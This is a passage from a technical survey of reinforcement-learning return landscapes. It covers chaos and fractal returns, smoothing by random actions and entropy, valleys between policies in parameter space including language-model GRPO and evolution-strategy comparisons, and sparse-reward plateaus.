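They give an example in which the bound is tight. The state s lies between −1 and 1. At each step, the policy multiplies s by a parameter θ, the environment clips the result at ±1, and the agent receives a penalty of |s|. With θ = 1.051, λ, which equals log θ here, is about 0.05. A rollout that starts at exactly 0 stays there and receives no penalty. One that starts at 0.001 reaches the edge after about 139 steps and then receives a penalty of 1 per step, which totals about 25 after discounting. One that starts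 at 0.000001 takes twice as long to reach the edge, and its discounted penalty there is about 6. Starting 1,000 times closer to zero therefore reduces the penalty only about fourfold, as the theorem allows.

A second example has the same exponent in the policy's parameters. In both examples, the return is infinitely steep only where the system rests at an unstable balance point, like a pencil on its tip. The examples prove that no better general bound is possible under these assumptions, but they don't show whether whole landscapes are jagged.

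Wang and colleagues computed the return of randomly initialised policies while moving them in small steps along an estimated gradient. For the acrobot, a two-link pendulum known for chaotic motion, the return was fairly smooth at low values of γ but completely jagged at γ = 0.99, even though each step changed the weights by only about 10⁻⁷. For a simple pendulum, the return followed a nearly straight line.

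They also estimated the exponent by adding random noise of standard deviation σ to the weights and measuring the variance of the return. On a Lipschitz landscape, this variance shrinks at least as fast as σ², so a plot of its logarithm against log σ has a slope of 2 or more. The pendulum's slope was 1.98, and the acrobot's estimated exponent was 0.43. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) shows similarly jagged landscapes for several simulated robots.

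Trained policies can be chaotic as well. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured Lyapunov exponents for agents trained with SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3, which learns a model of its environment. All three produced positive exponents on walking and running tasks. SAC and TD3 produced negative exponents on simpler tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. When the agents took no actions, the exponent was zero in every task, so the instability came from the policies' control of the robots.

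In one case, tilting a walking robot's torso by 0.0005 degrees made its motion clearly diverge within 50 steps. If the tilt had grown to 5 degrees by then, the exponent would be about 0.18. The exponent must exceed −log γ, not just zero, for a tiny change to alter the return sharply. For γ = 0.99 that threshold is about 0.01, so this rough estimate is well above it.

### Smooth in theory, steep in practice

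Real rollouts have a finite horizon, and Wang and colleagues point out that the objective is then provably smooth if the dynamics are differentiable. They approximated each infinite sum by its first 1,000 terms, so their jagged plots show functions that have gradients wherever the simulated physics is differentiable. The acrobot's exponent of 0.43 describes the range of disturbances they tried, and for small enough disturbances the curve would straighten out.

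That may be little help to a training algorithm. Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, prove that if one step stretches gaps by at most a factor K, the return over T steps is Lipschitz in the starting state, with a constant of at most

K_R × ((γK)^T − 1) / (γK − 1),

where K_R limits how fast the reward varies with the state. With K = e^0.05, γ = 0.99 and K_R = 1, this constant is about 1,300 for 100 steps and about 5 × 10^18 for 1,000. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discounted return lies between 0 and 100. At the second slope it would cross that whole range within 2 × 10⁻¹⁷, which is less than the gap between neighbouring numbers near 1 in standard double-precision arithmetic. The constant is again only an upper limit. But a computer could not tell a landscape that came anywhere near it from one with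 no gradient.

### How random actions smooth the landscape

Policy-gradient methods nevertheless train robots successfully. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024), in *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods*, attribute this partly to the randomness of the policy. Instead of a single action, the policy draws one from a bell curve whose mean μ comes from the network and whose standard deviation is σ. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. The average over the random action is

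L(μ, σ²) = ∫ Q(s, a) N(a; μ, σ²) da,

where N is the bell curve. This blurs Q over the actions near μ, and L is smooth in μ even where Q has no gradient.

The same equation describes how heat spreads through a material, with σ² as the elapsed time. The finest detail fades first, because a ripple of wavelength ℓ shrinks to exp(−2π²σ²/ℓ²) of its original height. With σ = 0.05, a ripple of wavelength 0.1 keeps less than 1% of its height, while one of wavelength 1 keeps 95%.

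Randomness in the environment can also make the return smoother. Rudd-Jones and colleagues show that if the distribution of next states shifts only moderately when the current state changes, the distribution of returns and its average both vary smoothly with the state. This condition fails in a fully observed chaotic system with no noise.

Blurring can change which action looks best, because the algorithm now optimizes L instead of the return of the policy without noise. Suppose the best action sits on a bell-shaped peak of height 10 and width 0.01, and the second-best action sits on one of height 2 and width 1. With σ = 0.1, the narrow peak shrinks to about 1.0 while the broad one stays at about 1.99, so the worse action has the higher peak in the blurred landscape.

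Wang and colleagues found an extreme case in a simulated drone with two propellers, which flips over unless both push equally hard. They started training at the optimal policy, calculated with classical control theory, and set σ to 0.1. Performance dropped after one round of updates and never recovered. The drone isn't chaotic, but its optimum is a peak so narrow that smoothing with this σ removes it.

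The roughness returns when there is too little randomness. On a task where the Hopper robot must stand still, training worked when σ, which sets the amount of randomness, was 0.05 or 0.5, but failed when it was 0.005 or 5. A plot of one successful run showed a landscape that was jagged around the initial policy and smooth around the trained one, so training had moved the robot out of chaotic motion. Roughness can therefore differ between parts of the same task's landscape.

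A value of σ that works well early in training may be too large later. Wang and colleagues show that for a single state with Q held fixed, the blurred function has no strict local peak while σ is above zero, because some nearby policy with less randomness always does better. Robots also usually need a deterministic policy in the end. But lowering σ brings back the original landscape, and a landscape with no defined gradient at any point has local peaks in every interval, however short. The absence of peaks for a single state also does not guarantee success, because the same weights serve many states, and the updates that would improve different states can cancel out.

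### What entropy changes

Programmers often keep a policy random by rewarding its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over its actions. The reward becomes r + τH, where H = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s) and τ sets the size of the bonus. They usually do this to encourage exploration, since a random policy tries more actions. Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018) asked in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* whether randomness also changes the return landscape.

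One study began with a grid of 25 squares that had a good reward in one corner and a poorer one in another. It calculated the gradient exactly, which ruled out sampling noise, yet about a quarter of the initial policies still ended up at the poorer reward. Adding an entropy bonus that faded during training reduced that share to zero. Without the bonus, the study found almost no slope around the poorer solution and no direction of improvement, whereas with it many directions led upwards.

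On simulated robots, they set σ directly and tested the trained policies without noise. In Hopper and Walker2d, training with more randomness produced final returns two to eight times those at σ = 0.1. The best learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was ten times as large at σ = 1 as at σ = 0.1. The curvature of the landscape also fluctuated less during training, which explains why larger steps were safe. In HalfCheetah, however, randomness hardly affected the landscape or the final returns, so the benefit depends on the task.

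### When a fall ends the rollout

The chaos theorem assumes that rewards and physics vary continuously. Many simulators break this assumption by ending a rollout as soon as the robot falls. Suppose a humanoid earns 1 point per step for up to 1,000 steps, and the simulator stops the rollout if its torso drops below 0.74 metres. If it stumbles at step 200 and its torso dips to 0.741 metres, it recovers and earns 1,000, but if its torso dips to 0.739 metres, it earns only 200. An arbitrarily small change in the policy's weights can move the lowest point across the threshold, and a deterministic policy's return then jumps by 800, even if the physics isn't chaotic.

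Random actions turn the jump in return into a slope. If they make the height of the lowest point vary with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, the chance of crossing the line changes gradually with the average height. Near the line, each millimetre of average height changes the expected return by about 32 points. The slope gets steeper as the randomness shrinks, reaching about 320 points per millimetre when the standard deviation is 1 millimetre.

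In *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation*, Xu, Makoviychuk and colleagues (2022) plotted this kind of landscape for a humanoid with a 1,000-step horizon. They varied a single weight of a trained policy and found a highly uneven, discontinuous curve. The gradient's length exceeded a million when they calculated it by tracing the effect of each action back through the simulated physics. That number reflects both the long horizon and the early stops. It also applies to methods that differentiate the simulator, whereas an ordinary policy gradient differentiates only the action probabilities.

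To fix this, they trained on windows of 32 steps and used a value network to estimate the rest of the return. This made the landscape much smoother, but it was again a substitute for the real one. *Model-Driven Policy Optimization in Differentiable Simulators via Stochastic Exploration* (2026) describes the same trade-off for planning problems with thresholds and logical conditions, which create both jumps and flat regions. Replacing the thresholds with smooth curves gives better gradients, but the objective resembles the original problem less as the smoothing increases.

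Early termination may also explain some results that chaos doesn't. Sullivan and colleagues found their most extreme cliffs in CartPole and Inverted Double Pendulum, where a rollout ends when the pole tips too far. Young and Pugeault measured negative exponents for SAC and TD3 on cart-and-pole tasks, but their rollouts always lasted 1,000 steps. The algorithms and versions of the task differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. HalfCheetah, where Ahmed and colleagues saw almost no smoothing from random actions, has no early termination, while Hopper and Walker2d do. None of these studies tested the effect directly by switching early termination on and off in the same task.

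### Why language models are different

Wang and colleagues name three conditions behind the fractal result: an infinite horizon, continuous states and exponential divergence. A language model in training does not meet the first two. It writes a limited number of tokens (words or word fragments), and its state is the text so far. Two different texts differ by at least one token, so there is no arbitrarily small difference for successive steps to amplify.

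One can also see the smoothness directly. For a question x, the expected return is

J(θ) = Σ_y p_θ(y|x) R(y), with p_θ(y|x) = Π_t p_θ(y_t | x, y_<t).

The sum runs over every possible answer y, and y_<t is the part of the answer before token t. The number of possible answers is finite because the vocabulary is fixed and the length is capped. The reward R(y) does not depend on the weights, because an automatic check gives the same text the same mark whichever model wrote it. If the network is smooth, each token probability is a smooth function of the weights. J is then a finite sum of constants times products of smooth functions, so it is also smooth.

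The policy-gradient formula also limits how steep J can be. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the gradient of log p for a single token has length at most G. The gradient of J is the average of the reward times the sum of these token gradients, so over L tokens its length is at most L × G. Ten times as many tokens raise this limit tenfold, whereas in the chaotic example, going from 100 to 1,000 steps raised the limit by a factor of about 10^15. The same reasoning applies to robots with random actions, but there G is roughly proportional to 1/σ, so it grows without bound as the policy becomes deterministic.

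Some language models' outputs do not vary smoothly with their weights. Mixture-of-experts models, for example, send each token to a few of many subnetworks, and a small change in the weights can change which ones they use. The argument also holds only if the reward rule is fixed and, for an agent that uses tools, the tools respond to the same commands with the same probabilities.

A smooth J can still have plateaus and valleys, and it can be steep. Suppose a correct answer needs 1,000 tokens in a row without a fatal mistake. If each token is safe with probability 0.9999, the model succeeds 90% of the time. At 0.999 it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 0.99 almost never. On a coarse plot, this drop would look like a cliff.

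Jumps can reappear under greedy decoding, where the model always writes the most probable token instead of sampling. If a small update lowers the top token's probability from 0.5001 to 0.4999 and another token overtakes it, the model writes that other token, and everything after it may change too. The score on that question can drop from 1 to 0, even though the chance of sampling the original token falls by only 0.0002. A plot of greedy scores can therefore contain jumps that are absent from the expected return that the training algorithm optimizes.

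## Whether valleys separate good policies in parameter space

Valleys are larger than cliffs and jumps, which occur within a short step of a policy. Finding a valley therefore requires comparing policies that are far apart and checking whether the return dips along every path between them.

### The interpolation test

The simplest path to try is the straight line between two trained networks of the same shape. If their weights are θ_A and θ_B, the line consists of

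θ(α) = (1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B, with α running from 0 to 1.

At α = 0.5, every weight is the average of the two originals. The researcher measures how well these intermediate policies perform without training them.

Papers define a barrier on this line differently. *BUMP* (2026) subtracts the average loss of the two endpoints from the highest loss on the line, while *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) compares the highest loss with that of the worse endpoint. Suppose two policies score 60 and 80, and the score rises steadily along the line between them. The first definition gives a barrier of 10, because the lowest score on the line is 60 and the endpoints average 70. The second gives no barrier, because the lowest score is that of the worse endpoint. The second definition is closer to what a valley means here, since a policy moving from 60 to 80 along this line would never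 score below 60.

A dip on the line does not show that every path dips. Take a tiny network with two hidden ReLU units. The first unit handles positive inputs and the second handles negative inputs, so that the output equals the input:

f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, −x) = x.

Swapping the two units gives a network that behaves identically, but each of its four weights has the opposite sign. On the line between the two networks the output is (1 − 2α)²x, and at the midpoint the weights and the output are all zero.

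With one extra idle unit, one can swap the two units while keeping the output equal to x. While the idle unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weight has no effect, so one can set it to match the first unit's. One can then gradually shift the outgoing weight from the first unit to its copy, which leaves the first unit idle and free to copy the second. Repeating these steps completes the swap.

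Real networks have far more units to reorder. The robot policies of Rahn and colleagues had two hidden layers of 256 units each, which can be ordered in more than 10^1,000 ways without changing the policy's behaviour. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) therefore reorders the units of one network to match the other before interpolating. This can remove the barrier between independently trained supervised networks, though it did not work early in training. Without this matching, the midpoint between two networks often has a very high loss, as *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes, and a researcher has to search for a curved path instead.

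### Policies from one run and from different runs

Rahn and colleagues applied the test to simulated robots, using 200 TD3 policies, including those from their work on post-update return distributions. They plotted the return along lines between policies with similar average returns. Lines between policies from different runs crossed wide stretches of poor return, but those between policies from the same run typically crossed none, even though at least 100,000 updates separated the two policies.

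They then counted collapses more systematically. For each robot, they sampled 500 pairs of policies from the same run and 500 from different runs, and placed 100 policies along the line between each pair. They estimated the average return near each policy by adding slight noise to its weights, and counted a collapse wherever that average fell below 10% of the lower endpoint's return. Collapses were much rarer within runs than between them. A smaller test with PPO on four Atari games, with at least 20 pairs of each kind per game, gave the same result.

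The 10% threshold counts only very deep dips as collapses. If both endpoints earn 3,000, a line along which the return falls to 400 is not counted. The count is therefore good evidence against deep valleys within a run, but the evidence against moderate ones comes mainly from the plotted examples, of which there are three per robot.

The dips between runs are harder to interpret. Independent runs start from different random weights, so nothing makes their units follow the same order, and Rahn and colleagues interpolated without matching them. They suggest that each run specialises in one family of behaviours. Matching the units first would help to test this. If the dips disappeared, the ordering caused them, but if they remained, a difference in behaviour would be a more likely explanation, although a curved path that avoids the dip might still exist.

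Two policies from the same run share both their initial weights and all the training up to the earlier policy. The robot experiment can't separate these two influences, but designs from supervised learning can. *Disentangling Linear Mode-Connectivity* (2023) compares runs that start from the same random weights but see the data in a different order, so they share only the initialisation. Frankle and colleagues train one network for a while, then train two copies of it separately. Straight low-loss lines between networks tend to require either matched units or a shared early stretch of training. On simple problems, such as recognising handwritten digits with a small network, the straight line often has low loss even without these conditions, according to *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025).

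One could run the same experiment on a robot by copying a policy partway through training and continuing each copy with its own random seed. Each copy would also learn from different data, collected in its own rollouts, so the copies might separate sooner than they would in supervised learning.

### Two training methods on one language model

Reinforcement learning on a language model begins from weights that already work. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) compared evolution strategies with GRPO, starting both from the same instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, which has four billion weights. They trained it on 200 questions from each of four tasks. In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. The other three tasks cover mathematics, chemistry and yes-or-no questions about a text (BoolQ). The table gives accuracy after training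 on one task at a time.

| Task | Base model | GRPO | Evolution strategies, 100 iterations | Evolution strategies, 300 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5% | 74.5% | 75.1% | 78.6% |
| Mathematics | 61.8% | 68.8% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| Chemistry | 63.4% | 74.9% | 68.1% | 76.5% |
| BoolQ | 83.7% | 86.6% | 87.2% | 88.1% |

The accuracies are similar, but evolution strategies used about 3.7 times as much computation as GRPO for 100 iterations and 11 times as much for 300.

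Hoy and colleagues also trained on the four tasks in sequence, using evolution strategies (100 iterations per task) and GRPO, and compared the weights after each task. Evolution strategies had moved the weights a distance of 87 from the base model after the first task and 173 after the fourth, while GRPO had moved them 1.0 and 1.8. The ratio of the two distances stayed between 87 and 107. The two updates were almost orthogonal, with a cosine between 0.0001 and 0.0003. The researchers then measured accuracy at α = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on the line between the two solutions. Accuracy changed smoothly, and the intermediate models often matched or beat both endpoints.

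Because GRPO moved so little, this line runs almost straight back from the evolved model to the base model. After the first task, the tested point closest to GRPO's solution is about 22 units from it, more than 20 times the length of GRPO's entire update. Accuracy also fell quickly past GRPO's solution in the direction of its update, so the good region is narrow in at least that direction. Five points are enough to find a broad barrier but could miss a narrow dip close to GRPO's solution.

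### Why evolution strategies travel so far

Hoy and colleagues explain the long distance as a random walk. In each iteration, evolution strategies try N randomly perturbed copies of the model and change the weights by

Δθ = (η/N) Σ Z_i ε_i.

Here ε_i is the i-th perturbation, η is the step size, and Z_i is that copy's reward after rescaling all N rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In a direction that doesn't affect the reward, Z_i is unrelated to ε_i, so the weights move at random. The rescaling keeps these random moves from dying out, even if the rewards differ only by noise. After T iterations on a flat landscape with d weights, the expected squared distance from the start is

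E‖θ_T − θ_0‖² = η²Td/N.

With their settings, η = 0.00075, N = 30 and d = 4.02 billion, this predicts a distance of about 86.8 after 100 iterations and 173.7 after 400. The measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0. The length of the update therefore carries very little information about the task. GRPO follows a gradient, which is close to zero in directions that don't affect the reward, so it accumulates much less of this drift.

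On this account, the two solutions are far apart mostly in directions that don't affect accuracy, and accuracy doesn't drop along the path between them. This holds only for the trained tasks, because a path that keeps one reward constant can still lower another. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, accuracy fell from 77.5% to 73.8% over the four stages with evolution strategies but rose to 78.3% with GRPO.

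The account also assumes that both methods reach the same optimum in the few directions that matter, which fits the cosines less well. If the evolved model's update contained all of GRPO's update plus random drift, the cosine after the first task would be about 1/87, or 0.011. The measured 0.0001 means evolution strategies moved less than 1% as far as GRPO along GRPO's direction. Perhaps most of GRPO's update is irrelevant to accuracy too, or perhaps the two methods improved the model through different changes. The smooth line is compatible with either explanation, but the second requires that half of one change plus half of the other help about as much as the whole of either.

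### A theorem that rules out valleys

Even a finely sampled straight line leaves the rest of weight space unexplored. Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2023), in *Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a good path always exists for one class of problems. They study the superlevel set, which contains every policy with an expected return of at least λ. The set is connected if a continuous path within it joins any two of its members. When this holds for every λ, the landscape has no valleys, because a path leads from any policy to any better one without the return falling below its starting value.

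The proof is simplest for a tabular policy, which stores a separate probability for each action in each state. Let μ₁(s) and μ₂(s) be the shares of time that policies π₁ and π₂ spend in state s. Zeng and colleagues connect the two policies by

π_α(a|s) = [αμ₁(s)π₁(a|s) + (1 − α)μ₂(s)π₂(a|s)] / [αμ₁(s) + (1 − α)μ₂(s)].

In each state, the mixture π_α gives more weight to the policy that spends more time there. The share of time π_α spends on each state-action pair is exactly the weighted average of the shares for π₁ and π₂. The average reward per step is the sum of each share times its reward, so it changes linearly between the two endpoints, with no valley between them.

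Suppose a robot moves between two rooms and earns 1 whenever it chooses to stay where it is and 0 whenever it chooses to change rooms. One time in a hundred, the opposite of its choice happens. One policy stays in the left room and leaves the right one, and a second does the reverse. Each spends 99% of its time in its preferred room and earns 0.99 per step. If their action probabilities are averaged, the robot chooses to leave half the time and earns 0.5 per step. On the path of Zeng and colleagues, the halfway policy stays in either room with probability 0.99, and every policy along the path earns 0.99 per step.

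The theorem requires finitely many states and actions, and under every policy the system must keep returning to every state without falling into a fixed cycle. For neural networks there are further conditions:

- Each state has its own distinct input to the network.
- The activation function always increases and can take any value. Leaky ReLU qualifies, but ordinary ReLU doesn't because it is flat for negative inputs.
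- The first layer is at least twice as wide as the number of states, and every later layer is narrower than the one before.

A grid with 25 squares would need a first layer of at least 50 units, which is easy to build. Rahn and colleagues' robots have a continuous range of states, and their networks use ordinary ReLU and two equally wide layers, so the theorem doesn't cover them. It also doesn't cover practical language models, whose states are texts, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 texts of just ten tokens. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their width condition is impractical for large problems.

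They also leave open what happens when the policy observes only part of the state. Earlier work they cite on a standard control problem found connected level sets when the controller observes the full state and disconnected ones when it observes only part of it. True valleys may therefore be more common with partial information.

### Why training may miss a path that exists

Zeng and colleagues build their path from both endpoints, but a learner has only its current policy and an estimate of the slope there. Connectedness does rule out isolated lower peaks, because such a peak would be a separate piece of the superlevel set at its own height. A policy can still stall on a plateau, or anywhere else the gradient is zero. Zeng and colleagues illustrate this with a volcano-shaped function. Its superlevel sets are all discs or rings, and therefore connected, but the gradient is zero at the bottom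 of the crater. For tabular policies, other results they cite rule out suboptimal points with zero gradient.

Noise can also push a learner back along a path that looks level. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, studied low-loss paths between image classifiers. To find each path, their algorithm placed a chain of networks between two endpoints and lowered the loss of each network, while spring-like forces held the chain together. The loss stayed low along the paths, but the curvature rose towards the middle, so the low-loss region became narrower there.

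A simple example is the loss ½g(y)x², where y is the position along the path, x is the distance from it and g is the curvature. The loss is zero for every y when x = 0, so there is no barrier along the path. But noisy updates keep moving x away from zero, where the gradient also moves y towards lower curvature. The average drift in y is proportional to the amount of noise and to g′(y)/g(y), so it disappears without noise.

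The classifiers behaved as this predicts. When Di Carlo and colleagues started training a network partway along a path and restricted it to that path, it moved back towards an endpoint, even where that raised the loss slightly. Smaller batches and higher learning rates, which both add noise, made it move faster. Policy gradients can be very noisy, so the same effect might be strong in reinforcement learning, but experiments on image classifiers can't establish that.

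### Whether pretraining explains the missing barrier

The absence of a barrier in Qwen3-4B may have little to do with reinforcement learning. Pretraining could have placed the model in a broad region of good weights, which neither method then left. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, provide some support for this. They added random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.005 per weight, to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. The share of noise samples that improved accuracy by a given margin rose steadily with model size. The small models sat near a local peak of accuracy, where most changes did harm, while the large ones had many better models nearby. The drift in Hoy and colleagues' experiment was about 0.0027 per weight after all four tasks, so it would fit well inside the region that Gan and Isola explored, if Qwen3-4B resembles the larger Qwen2.5 models.

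Gan and Isola also trained small networks to continue curves, and found that the type of pretraining mattered. Without pretraining, small random changes to the starting weights hardly altered the predictions. After pretraining on many kinds of curve, such changes produced many different continuations, some better than the unchanged network's.

The improvements might not reflect the shape of the landscape, though. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains, then left the weights unchanged and added a random bias to the scores from which the model picks its next token. On most reasoning tasks, this worked at least as well as perturbing all the weights. They attribute the gains to varied outputs, selection and voting. Their result weakens the case that experts are abundant near the pretrained weights, but it doesn't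 show that the region of working models around them is narrow, since many perturbed models still worked.

The width of the region also depends on the behaviour. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that a random search found better models for a set of school mathematics problems in 12 of 18 cases. For the three behaviours with the narrowest regions, the search found no improvement for any model. A flat line between two solutions for Countdown is therefore weak evidence about rarer skills or about valleys between strategies.

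Hoy and colleagues did not vary the pretraining, so their comparison can't test whether a broad pretrained region explains the result. Repeating the comparison across model sizes would begin to test this. With the same step size, population and number of iterations, the random drift per weight is the same at every size. If the explanation is right, barriers should be more common in a model with 0.5 billion weights than in one with 32 billion.

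GRPO ran for only about 80 updates per task, and a longer run might leave the region, so longer training would be another test. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* argues that averaging the weights of an Instruct model and a Thinking model, which is tuned for longer reasoning, still gives well-behaved models. This suggests that heavier post-training need not create a barrier. A more direct test would be to interpolate between two long runs of the same algorithm from one base model, at many points and at several stages of training.

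The strongest test would use two models of the same design, pretrained separately from different random weights. A straight path between them could cross a barrier merely because their units are in a different order, so researchers would need to match the units and also search for curved paths. They would also have to measure the barrier between the two models before reinforcement learning. Any barrier at that stage comes from pretraining, so only a later change in it would show whether reinforcement learning had separated the models further.

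## Sparse rewards as plateaus

Training can stall even without a valley to cross, because the policy almost never earns a reward. The gradient still points uphill, but it is so small that following it takes a very long time, and an estimate of it from sampled rollouts is usually zero.

### How long a low success rate lasts

In the lever machine, the policy succeeds with probability p, and the expected return has slope p(1 − p). Suppose the learner knows this slope exactly and changes θ at a rate equal to it. Then p grows at the rate

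dp/dt = p²(1 − p)².

While p is small, dp/dt is about p², which gives 1/p(t) ≈ 1/p(0) − t. Leaving a small starting value p(0) therefore takes about 1/p(0) units of time, where one unit is 1/η updates with step size η. Under the full equation, p takes 1,013 units to climb from 0.001 to 0.5. Almost half of that time is spent getting from 0.001 to 0.002, so the learning curve looks flat for most of the run and then rises sharply. A supervised learner, whose slope is 1 − p, needs only 7.9 units for the same climb.

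Tasks that require many correct choices start with a tiny p. If a rollout earns 1 only when twenty binary choices are all correct, and the policy makes them at random, then p = (1/2)^20 = 1/1,048,576. Suppose each choice has its own parameter and is correct with probability q. The slope for each parameter is q^20(1 − q), which is 1/2,097,152 at the start. All twenty choices improve together, so the wait is shorter than 1/p, but q still takes about 237,000 units of time to reach 0.9, compared with about ten for a supervised learner.

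Those figures are for exact gradients. A learner that estimates gradients from samples needs about a million rollouts, on average, to see its first success, and its parameters don't change until then.

### Answer groups without a signal

Language models trained with GRPO face the same problem on each question. GRPO samples a group of G answers and gives each one the advantage

A_i = (R_i − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R).

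If all the answers are right or all are wrong, this becomes 0/0. Standard implementations then set the advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes, and the reward has no effect on the weights. When each answer is right with probability p, the chance of a mixed group is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

When each answer has a probability p = 0.001 of being correct and each group has G = 16 answers, only about 1.6% of groups mix correct and incorrect answers and so give a signal. For half of the groups to be mixed, p has to reach about 4.2%. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85% of groups carried no gradient at the worst point of training, which left the policy "effectively frozen".

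In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a model with about a billion weights had to solve school mathematics problems. With one prompt, it followed the required answer format 62.6% of the time but was right only 0.08% of the time. At that rate, about 99.4% of groups of 8 answers would be all wrong, so a run of 200 steps would go through 6,400 groups to find about 40 useful ones, which mix right and wrong answers. A prompt with three worked examples moved the model off the plateau without any training, by raising the success rate to 18.3%, at which 80% of groups are mixed.

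These percentages assume that all questions are equally hard. If the model always solved 18.3% of the questions and never solved the others, the average would be the same but no group would be mixed. Real question sets fall between these two cases, so a calculation from the average success rate overstates the share of useful groups.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that with right-or-wrong rewards, the update for one question is exactly

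(√(k(G − k)) / G) × (s₊ − s₋),

where k is the number of right answers. The vectors s₊ and s₋ are the average directions in weight space that make the right and the wrong answers more likely. In the lever machine, their difference is always 1. For small p the average update is then about p√(G − 1), or 3.9p with 16 answers, compared with p for the plain gradient. The policy leaves the plateau about four times sooner, but the wait still grows as 1/p. With extremely large groups, the average update approaches √(p(1 − p)), and the climb from 0.001 to 0.5 takes only 63 units. But a group has to be many times larger than 1/p for this to hold, so each update would need thousands of answers.

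Some variants of GRPO are designed to avoid the wasted groups. DAPO replaces unanimous groups with new samples, as *EP-GRPO* (2026) explains. This keeps every update informative but doesn't reduce the number of answers needed to find a success. At p = 0.001 and G = 16, it takes about 63 groups, or 1,000 answers, to get one mixed group. RL-ZVP, another variant, computes nonzero advantages from the entropy of each token, so a unanimous group still changes the weights. If every answer was wrong, though, the reward doesn't indicate which one came closest.

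*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86, across training checkpoints, between performance and the share of problems for which the model produced no correct answer. That fits the account above, but a weaker model fails more problems whatever the cause of its weakness, so the correlation doesn't show that missing gradients held the model back.

### Flat regions in Atari games

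Sullivan and colleagues included six Atari games with sparse rewards in their survey, and several of these games have surfaces with large flat regions. In Freeway, flat areas at different heights surround a single smooth peak. Pitfall! is mostly flat, with several deep pits. In Private Eye, a peak with a much higher return lies far from the trained agent, beyond a region of zero reward. The games with frequent rewards have larger and smoother peaks.

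The plots for Montezuma's Revenge, Solaris and Venture show higher points that training had not found near the agent, though sampling noise alone could explain those in Montezuma's Revenge and Venture. Sullivan and colleagues note that sparse rewards can cause two problems, making the surface flat where the agent never sees a difference in reward and spiky where rewards are rare and noisy.

Success may still be possible where a plot of the return looks flat. If 10,000 rollouts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.0003, and the exact gradient would then be nonzero. Some plateaus are harmless because the return is already at its maximum, as on the wide plateaus in CartPole and Inverted Pendulum.

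### Slow progress with exact gradients

Sampling explains only part of the delay. Consider a policy that stores a separate number for each action in each state and converts these into probabilities with softmax, the many-action version of the lever machine's formula. The slope for one of those numbers is

d(s) × π(a|s) × A(s, a) / (1 − γ),

where d(s) is the discounted share of time the policy spends in state s. If the policy rarely reaches a state, or rarely takes the right action there, the slope is tiny however large the advantage A is.

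Agarwal and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, prove how small the gradient can get in a chain of H + 2 states. Each state offers four actions, and the only reward is at the far end, which the agent reaches by repeatedly choosing one particular action. The theorem assumes that every rollout starts at the near end, that the discount factor is H/(H + 1), that the parameters are the action probabilities, and that the policy gives the right action a probability below 1/4 in every state. If H is above about 560, the gradient then has length at most (1/3)^(H/4). With H = 600, the gradient is below 10⁻⁷¹, although the best policy's discounted return is at least 75 higher than the current policy's. Many higher derivatives are just as small, so methods that use curvature to escape saddle points don't help much either.

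The result depends heavily on the single starting point. Agarwal and colleagues show that if rollouts can start anywhere in the chain, gradient ascent on the action probabilities needs a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. The result also doesn't apply to every learning method, since older algorithms that track what they have explored solve the chain with a manageable number of samples. *MADE* (2021) found that exact policy gradients also do better on this chain with an entropy bonus, or with a bonus for leaving explored regions.

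For softmax policies, however, starting everywhere isn't always enough. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, assume exact gradients, a uniformly random initial policy and rollouts that start equally often in every state. For any discount factor above 0.96 and any sufficiently large number of states |S|, they construct a problem with at most three actions per state. With a small step size η, softmax gradient ascent needs at least

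(c₁/η) × |S|^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

updates to bring the average shortfall in return down to 0.07. Here c₁ and c₂ are constants, and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead rewards matter.

The delay comes from a chain of key states. The time needed to learn the right behaviour in each is at least about the 1.5th power of the time needed two states earlier. If the first took 1,000 updates, then, ignoring constants, the states two, four and six places later would take 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion.

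Agarwal and colleagues prove that softmax gradient ascent eventually reaches the best policy if every state is a possible start and the steps are small enough. They also show that the return from each starting state never falls during training. Both results hold in the problem Li and colleagues constructed, where the policy keeps improving but too slowly to be useful. Li and colleagues designed this problem to be hard, so it shows how bad a plateau can be but not how common such plateaus are.

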